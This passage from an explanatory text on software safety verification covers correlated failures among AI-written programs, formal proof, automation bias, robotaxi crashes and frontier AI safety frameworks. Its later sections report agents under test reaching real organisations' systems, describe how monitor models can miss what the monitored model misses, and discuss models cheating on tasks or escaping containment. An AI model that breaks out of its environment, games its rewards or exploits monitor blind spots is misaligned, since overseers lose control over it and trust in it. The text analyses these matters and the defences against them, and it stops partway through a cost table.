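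Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment using its original specification. They replaced the human programmers with AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little human help. They used 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

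More than half of the programs never failed, but many of the others shared one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 contains all of them. The mistake occurred in all three languages and in agents from several companies.

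Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful, because having three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program produced more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so voting mostly protected against that one program. It failed on 1% of cases, and another thousand tests would almost certainly have exposed it.

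*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models and 224 programming problems, so its result depends less on any one specification. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup is most needed.

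Models also make the same mistakes as each other outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken majority voting. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

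Studies disagree on whether better models will differ more in their errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models had more distinct failures. The studies use different tasks and measures, and most of the models are now old, so either trend could have changed.

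These results also show that one AI model can check another only to a limited extent. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An engineer who relies on a second model as an independent safeguard would need to measure how often both models are wrong on the same question.

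### Formal proof and what it assumes

A test shows what a program does with one input. A formal proof is a logical argument that a program meets its specification for every input, and a computer can check it step by step.

The factorial of a number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 4 is 24. A short program can calculate it with two rules. If the number is 0, the answer is 1. Otherwise, the answer is the number multiplied by the factorial of the number before it. A proof that the program is correct has two steps:

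1. The program gives the right answer for 0.
2. If it gives the right answer for one number, it gives the right answer for the next.

The proof that the factorial program is correct covers every number, which no amount of testing could do. However, it assumes that numbers can be as large as necessary, which is true in mathematics but not in every programming language. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, ran the program in two languages and asked for the factorial of 30. One gave the correct answer, which has 33 digits. The other gave 458,793,068,007,522,304, which is wrong because that language stores whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and factorials stop fitting at 21.

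A more careful proof would include the size limit and fail, which would alert the programmer. But every proof assumes that the specification is right, that its description of the computer and the outside world is accurate, and that the tool checking the proof works. Bernardi and colleagues note that a proof may apply only to a model of the program.

#### A compiler with a proof

The best evidence that proof prevents faults comes from compilers, which translate the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built a tool that generates random C programs and spent three years using it to test compilers. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and, more dangerously,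 mistranslated some without warning.

One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. The other compilers all had faults in their middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster, but CompCert had none there. In about six years of processor time, the tool found no wrong translations in CompCert's early 2011 development version.

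The study found errors in an earlier version of CompCert, in parts that the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The developers' description of the processor did not include that limit because they assumed that the next program in the chain would reject such a number, which it did.

One compiler is a small sample, and its developers may have been unusually good. But the pattern is hard to explain by talent alone, since the same people wrote the parts with errors and the parts without. The proof also had a practical benefit, as CompCert let Airbus cut the longest running time of some of its software by 12%, according to Bernardi and colleagues.

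#### Distributed systems with a proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with formal proofs of correctness. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network, for example to keep copies of a database in agreement. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

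They found no errors in the protocols, the rules for cooperation that the developers had proved correct. Most of the bugs were in the ordinary code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, one system assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do. Other bugs were in the specifications, and a few were in the verification tools, which could report success when a proof had failed.

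Fonseca and colleagues then wrote a testing tool that concentrated on these boundaries and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. So testing is still worthwhile after a proof, but testers should direct it at the assumptions rather than at what the proof has settled. The study counted bugs only in systems with proofs, so it does not show how many more there would have been without the proofs.

### Whether test coverage predicts fault detection

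Safety standards often measure the depth of testing by how much of the code the tests reach, as in the three grades of coverage for airliner software. To study whether coverage helps find faults, researchers usually plant small errors in a program, such as a "less than" in place of a "greater than", and count how many the tests detect.

For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs. Sets with higher coverage detected more of the planted errors, but mainly because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than the simplest kind.

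Nogueira and colleagues put a lot of effort into the tests for their AI-written programs. The tests ran 96.7% of the lines in the reference programs but detected only 86.1% of the planted errors, partly because a test can run a line of code without checking the result. Some of the undetected errors changed nothing that a user could notice, so the real gap is smaller.

Coverage is still useful despite this finding. A project whose tests reach only 40% of its code has never tested the other 60%. Inozemtseva and Holmes also compared test sets of equal size, whereas in practice a coverage requirement makes people write more tests, and those tests find faults.

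In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gregory Gay and colleagues found that tests a tool generated only to satisfy a coverage rule often detected fewer faults in avionics software than the same number of random tests. Coverage was more useful for adding to existing tests. This supports the order in DO-178C, where coverage comes after tests written from the requirements. It also means that a company can satisfy the wording of the strictest grade with poor tests.

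The premise that deeper checking lowers the chance of failure is therefore well supported for some methods and weakly supported for others. A proof removed a whole class of errors from a compiler. Voting among separate programs made failures about 17 times rarer, far less than the several hundred times expected if the programs had failed independently. Stricter coverage, which standards rely on most to distinguish one level from the next, has the weakest support. All of these experiments counted faults or failures in the laboratory. None compared how similar systems with different amounts of checking performed in service, which is the comparison needed to test the premise.

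### People who supervise automation

Many companies rely on a person to catch what their checks miss. This works only if the person notices the mistake and acts in time.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task, responding to events shown on instruments that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave bad advice.

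Students with the aid missed about four in ten of the events that the aid missed. Students without an aid missed almost none, because they were watching the instruments. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two times in three, even though the instruments in front of them were correct. Missing an event the aid missed is an error of omission, and following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission.

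A supervisor who misses four in ten failures reduces the rate of undetected failures by a factor of 2.5. Engineers usually want an independent safeguard to reduce it by a factor of 100 or more. The students were not trained pilots and the simulation was simple, so these rates do not apply directly to a cockpit. But professional airline pilots also made both kinds of error in related experiments by the same group.

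In a later experiment, the group found that two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone. Like the programmers in 1986, the crew members did not fail independently, because both trusted the same aid. Training people about the problem reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

Partly automated cars create the same situation, because the car steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). After about half an hour, the car came to an obstacle that it would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some had expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks whether a driver is looking ahead would have found nothing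 wrong with them. (A later section covers a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test driver was supervising an automated car.)

Experts also follow wrong advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to about 46%.

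Better automation can make human supervision worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI. Recruiters who knew that their AI was very accurate put in less effort and made worse decisions than those who had a less accurate one. This is a problem for any design that relies on a person to handle rare faults, because the better the checking works, the fewer failures the supervisor sees and the less reason they have to stay alert.

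Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a 2024 review and found that a person with AI help usually did better than a person alone, but that on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the person and to do worse when it was the AI. This is a problem for human supervision, since organisations usually automate a task because the machine is better at it. Most of these experiments tested AI advice rather than watching for a rare and dangerous fault, which is probably harder.

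### The false missile alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile engine flames.

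Petrov explained his reasoning to the journalist David Hoffman for *"I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut"* (Washington Post, 1999), and said he was never certain he was right. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, because such a small attack would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. The warning system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed no missiles, although they might not yet have been in range.

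This was an excellent example of human supervision, and it may have prevented a catastrophe. But one success is weak evidence of how often officers in his position would succeed. Even if each had only a 5% chance of making the right judgement, a single attempt would still succeed one time in 20. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the success rate is at least 5%.

It is also impossible to tell from the event whether the officer had good judgement or a habit of doubt. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right that night but wrong in a real attack. Measuring how good a supervisor is requires counting both the false warnings they reject and the real ones they accept. The 1983 event was a single case, and nobody could repeat it with a different officer.

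Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm are more informative than the fact that he was right. He could compare the satellite warning with the radar screens and his knowledge of how an American attack would probably look, and he had reason to distrust the system. The students in the flight experiment also had independent instruments, but they had learned not to check them because the aid was mostly reliable. The Patriot crew at Dhahran had no sign that their clock was wrong, and the operator in Tyler, Texas, saw on her screen the treatment she had asked for.

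The evidence supports using a human supervisor as an extra safeguard when that person has a separate source of information, enough time, and regular practice with real or simulated failures, but it does not support checking the software less because a supervisor is present. A company that wants credit for a supervisor in its risk rating could measure how many planted failures its own operators catch and use that number, as it would for any other component.

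## Cars and agents controlled by AI

Companies that test self-driving cars have also relied on human supervisors, and the first pedestrian killed in such a test was hit by a car with a supervisor in the driver's seat. These cars contain controllers that learn their behaviour from data, but most of the checks in the safety standards assume that somebody wrote the behaviour down.

### Why a learned controller is hard to check

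A self-driving car uses a detector to find pedestrians in camera pictures. People build the detector from examples, without writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. They mark the pedestrians in a very large set of pictures, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the detector until its answers match the marks as closely as possible.

Engineers therefore have no full specification to verify the detector against. "Find every pedestrian" leaves open whether to count a person pushing a bicycle, a child in a costume or a man on a poster. The marked pictures serve as the specification instead. If none of them shows a person pushing a bicycle at night, a reviewer has no written list of requirements that would reveal the gap.

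Test coverage is also much less informative for AI detectors. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, but a typical detector performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so one photograph of an empty road can run nearly all of its code.

The test pictures may also differ from what the car meets on the road. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 20 at night. If 98% of the pedestrians in the test pictures are in daylight, the detector misses about 1 in 500 in the test. A robotaxi that meets half its pedestrians after dark would miss about 1 in 40. Even though nobody made a mistake in the test, it fails the condition that Ladkin and Littlewood set for operating records, that future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones.

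The obvious remedy is to add night pictures and retrain the detector, but retraining can change its behaviour everywhere at once. If the old version missed 20 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 12, those 12 might include five people in wheelchairs whom the old version found. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often show that a change cannot affect some other part, and so retest only the parts it can affect. After retraining, the engineer has to repeat all the tests, and under Littlewood's cautious rule the detector's record in service starts again from zero.

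In a 2025 report on machine learning, the National Academies attribute part of the difficulty to a difference between two professions. Machine-learning researchers mostly judge a model by its average score on test data, while safety engineers look for the rare cases that could kill somebody. An average can also hide repeated errors on the same person. A car's cameras take many successive pictures of each pedestrian, so missing a person in one is usually harmless, but getting the same person wrong in picture after picture is dangerous.

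### Tempe, 2018: five seconds of changing classifications

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second). The times in this table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar, one of the car's sensors, measures distance with laser pulses.

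| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
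| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an emergency, but the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car starts to plan a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it could not detect that she was moving, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay still. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or cyclist normally does.

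The car had time to stop when the system first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle. It was about 50 metres away and, by calculation, needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits, which capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and made it build up gradually. When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away.

The software then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the braking that the design permitted could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation the design called for an alarm and a gentle slowdown, not hard braking to make the collision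 less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The operator was supposed to step in when the software failed, but she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for not recognising that people who supervise automation tend to stop paying attention, a tendency the experiments in the last section would predict. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no safety division of its own and no formal safety plan.

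Uber had also disabled an independent safeguard, the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, whenever its own system was driving. The braking could cut the car's speed by up to 28 miles per hour before a collision with a pedestrian, but it was designed to do so at speeds up to 43 miles per hour, and the car was going slightly faster than that for most of the approach. AECL made a similar choice when it left the older interlocks out of the Therac-25.

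After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision. It also re-enabled Volvo's braking. None of these changes depended on better training. Unstable classification is typical of a learned component, but ordinary design decisions made it deadly. Analysts could have found those decisions by doing a hazard analysis of what the car would do if a classification kept changing.

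Driving more miles would have been a poor way to find the problem. Uber's test cars had already travelled the route about 50,000 times without such a crash. By the 3/T rule, that record supports a crash rate no higher than about one in 17,000 trips. Very few of the 50,000 trips can have included someone crossing there in the dark.

### Cruise, 2023: the manoeuvre after the impact

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the car then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

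Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the system correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, but then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact. After a side impact the car was supposed to drive to the outermost lane, whereas a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes the manoeuvre to the system failing to detect where the woman was, misjudging which part of the car had hit her, and getting the car's own position wrong.

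Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible because a car standing in traffic is a hazard, but it is the wrong response when a person may be under the car. If the system has just lost track of a pedestrian, that is a good reason for the car to stay where it is. Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly concludes from the crash that Cruise automated too much of what the car did after a collision, and that a standard routine for reaching a low-risk state is not good enough in a complicated situation (Koopman, 2024).

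Cruise showed regulators a video of the crash, but it initially told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the state's stated reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. A regulator that hears only about the first stop will underestimate the risk, much as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

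Most of what outsiders know about these exchanges comes from a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that the review contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. This is less of a problem for the technical findings, but Cruise paid for those too.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has about 4,000 driverless cars and voluntarily publishes the miles they drive. Other American operators don't have to publish their mileage either, so outsiders have difficulty working out their crash rates.

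*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human rates based on state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. Human Progress lists the reductions in crashes with a reported injury as 96% at intersections, 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for crashes with cyclists. The study comes from Waymo itself, which is a reason to look for an outside check.

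In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers. A major difficulty in such comparisons is that robotaxi companies must report tiny bumps that ordinary drivers never mention to the police. IIHS researchers therefore read the federal reports and kept only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported. These made up 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about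 203 over the same distance, a difference much too large to be chance. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo's crash rate, compared with that of human drivers, varies widely between cities. Waymo beat human drivers by 76% in Phoenix and by 71% in Los Angeles, but by only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, its cars crashed 4% more often than people did. Waymo may therefore perform very differently in the next city it enters, and the national average is a poor guide to how much checking that city needs.

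Critics also object that the human drivers used for comparison include people in old cars without automatic emergency braking, so the difference might mostly reflect newer brakes and sensors (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims that tested this idea. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo cars had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

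The estimates have also stayed stable as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Waymo's safety page says the company had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, and Infobae reports an estimate of 82% fewer for those miles. These studies draw largely on the same crash reports, so they are only partly independent, but the insurance claims are a separate source and agree with them.

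There is less evidence about deaths. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death that RAND's researchers calculated a company would need to show that its cars match human drivers. But Waymo has changed its software many times over those miles, and at least one of its cars has been in a fatal crash, when another driver ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco in January 2025.

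Waymo's record is good evidence that a car with learned components can be safer on average than human drivers on the roads where it operates. It is less reassuring about faults that all the cars share. In May 2025 Waymo issued a software recall for about 1,200 cars because some had driven into gates and chains across the road. In December it issued another for more than 3,000 cars that could drive past stopped school buses, which American law forbids while children are getting on or off. The school district in Austin had reported several such incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software.

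The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had opened an investigation into the school bus incidents in October. In January 2026 NTSB began its own investigation of them, and NHTSA opened another after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is also investigating traffic violations by Teslas using a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise.

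Cars that behave the same way can also cause trouble without crashing. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city, partly because so many sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once. A crash rate per mile does not count blocked streets.

Koopman argues that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases, according to Infobae. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, although his own institute's result favours Waymo.

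### Run-time monitors

If engineers cannot verify a learned controller deeply enough, they can put a simple component beside it and verify that. A run-time monitor watches the complex system and takes over, or stops it, when a limit is crossed. In a car it could work like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a path and speed for the next few seconds.
2. The monitor reads the car's speed and the distance to the nearest solid object in its lane. It doesn't try to classify the object.
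3. It calculates the distance the car needs to stop, d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the deceleration.
4. If the object is closer than that distance plus a margin, the monitor overrides the controller and brakes.

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 4 + 29 = 33 metres to stop. In Tempe, Herzberg was about 28 metres away when the system first placed her partly in the car's lane. Braking then would not have avoided the collision, but by this calculation it would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 15. To stop the car in time, the monitor would also have had to work out that something was moving towards the lane. It could do that from two positions measured a moment apart, without deciding whether the object was a person or a bicycle.

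Such a monitor can be a short, conventional program with a written specification, so traditional verification methods apply to it. ISO 26262 allows a team to divide a demanding requirement between two sufficiently independent components, so the team can focus most of its checking on the monitor. The learned controller still needs testing, because a bad one would trigger the monitor constantly.

The difficulty is false alarms. A cloud of steam or a drifting plastic bag can also show up on the sensors, and a car that brakes hard for one may be hit from behind. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents the company recorded before Tempe. Engineers could reduce false alarms by teaching the monitor to recognise steam, but the monitor would then contain a learned component too. The school-bus rule has the same problem, because although it is easy to write that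 a car must stop for a bus with its stop sign out, a monitor has to recognise the bus before it can apply the rule.

A monitor also needs a safe action to switch to. Braking is usually safe for a car in a city, but Cruise's car created danger when its safety routine made it move, and an airplane cannot stop in mid-air.

Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless prefer to build safety around such guards. They argue that engineers need to understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely, which they consider infeasible for learned components. They therefore favour designs that trust these components as little as possible over efforts to make the components themselves trustworthy. They admit that a self-driving car can hardly perceive the road without machine learning, so some trust remains, and they suggest reducing it by combining different kinds of sensors and safeguards. The National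 Academies also treat safety as a property of the whole system, and want more research on detecting when a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data.

A guard can only enforce a limit that someone can state and measure, which is the strongest reason to work on the model's own behaviour as well. Stopping distance is easy to measure, but many kinds of bad driving are not. Cars seem to need both kinds of work, but the argument that deaths will be prevented should rest mainly on the guard, because outsiders can check it.

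### Standards and law for machine learning

Standards bodies have started to adapt their rules, but most of the new documents are guidance, drafts or provisional specifications. The new documents also have different requirements from the older standards.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Safety of vehicles that drive without human supervision | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Use of AI in safety functions | Technical report, 2024, with no binding requirements |
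| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Provisional specification, 2024 |
| ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft | In development since 2019 by a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies |

Under UL 4600, the developer must provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard doesn't prescribe techniques for each level. This approach is close to what Thomas recommends, and it suits learned components because nobody yet knows which techniques would justify which level. But a persuasive writer can make a weak argument look strong.

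ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car standards to the data and training that produce a model. ISO normally reviews provisional documents like this one after three years, so a review is due around the end of 2027. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI components by whether developers can meet existing safety standards with them, and a more formal successor, TS 22440, has been in preparation. Aviation has moved more cautiously. The early European guidance concentrates on models whose training ends before they enter service, so that the version in flight is the one engineers checked. Any later improvement needs new evidence.

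The European Union's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Providers have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training and test data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and make the system suitably accurate, robust and open to human oversight. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, such as screening job applicants, rather than by a measured failure rate.

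A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. Cars and aircraft fall mostly outside these duties because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws, so most of a European robotaxi company's obligations will come from other laws.

### Capability thresholds for general-purpose models

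A self-driving car only drives, and engineers can list most of the hazards it will meet on the road. A general-purpose AI agent can write programs, search the internet and operate other software, so there is no obvious end to the list of harms it could cause. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of real organisations, in some cases because nobody had properly isolated the test environment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards.

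The leading AI developers rate their models by what the models could help someone do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies of this kind in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under these policies, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and halts development or deployment if its safeguards are inadequate.

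OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. If a model reaches High, the company will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" its risks. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. People who want to release the model therefore also control its rating, as was the case at Boeing.

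These thresholds rate risk almost entirely by impact, as the software levels for airliners do. A higher level in aviation requires deeper checks of the software itself, but a higher capability threshold mainly requires stronger protection around the model, because nobody knows how to check a model to that depth.

The scheme was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied its strictest controls anyway, which is the cautious way to handle an uncertain rating, but it took time and computing power. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to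 the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

The monitoring resembles a run-time monitor in a car but is slower. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and if staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A pause after an hour may prevent some harms but come far too late for others. The monitors are also learned components, so they can miss the same problems as the model they monitor, as the experiments with groups of models showed. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet is closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby mean by a guard, because engineers can test the barrier without understanding the model.

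Testing before release can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model built for long tasks, observed failures that its existing tests had not captured, and paused access while it wrote new tests. It is good that OpenAI found these failures without waiting for an accident outside the company, but it took real use to show what the tests were missing.

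OpenAI went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new abilities appear as models improve.

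OpenAI's guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, contain it in a secure environment, and monitor its actions, keeping records that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They are voluntary, and OpenAI wrote them for its own work.

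*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for frontier AI models from the standpoint of the industries that have long used them. The main risk is that a developer adopts the format without the evidence that makes it valuable. At Sizewell, the safety case rested on analysis of the code, tests of the shutdown system and a much simpler second system. A safety case for an AI model would need comparable evidence for each important claim, but there is no agreed test for a claim such as "the model will not try to escape its environment".

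OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm. During research it therefore depends mainly on containment and monitoring, with no live internet access for frontier training, and it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. As a model gains broader access, OpenAI expects alignment and controls on the wider system to become more important, because a useful agent cannot stay in a sealed environment. Users then depend more on the model's own good behaviour at the stage when a failure could affect the most people.

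## How much verification a given risk justifies

OpenAI's extra monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power used by the activity it covers, and MC/DC tests add a lot to the cost of an airliner's software. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces expected harm. A simplified calculation shows how the right amount of checking grows with the possible loss.

### An illustrative calculation

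All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a program that has had only ordinary checks has a probability p₀ of causing one serious failure during its life, and the failure would cost L. Its developers can buy extra units of checking. Each unit costs c and cuts the probability of failure tenfold. If they buy v units:

total cost = c·v + p₀·10^(−v)·L

The term c·v is the price of the checking, and the rest is the expected loss that remains. The total is lowest when a little more checking would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens when c = 2.303·p₀·L·10^(−v). (The 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10.) Solving for v gives the best number of units:

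v* = log₁₀(2.303·p₀·L/c)

Now let a unit cost $1 million and let p₀ be 1 in 100.

| Loss if the program fails | Expected loss before extra checks | Best number of extra units | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
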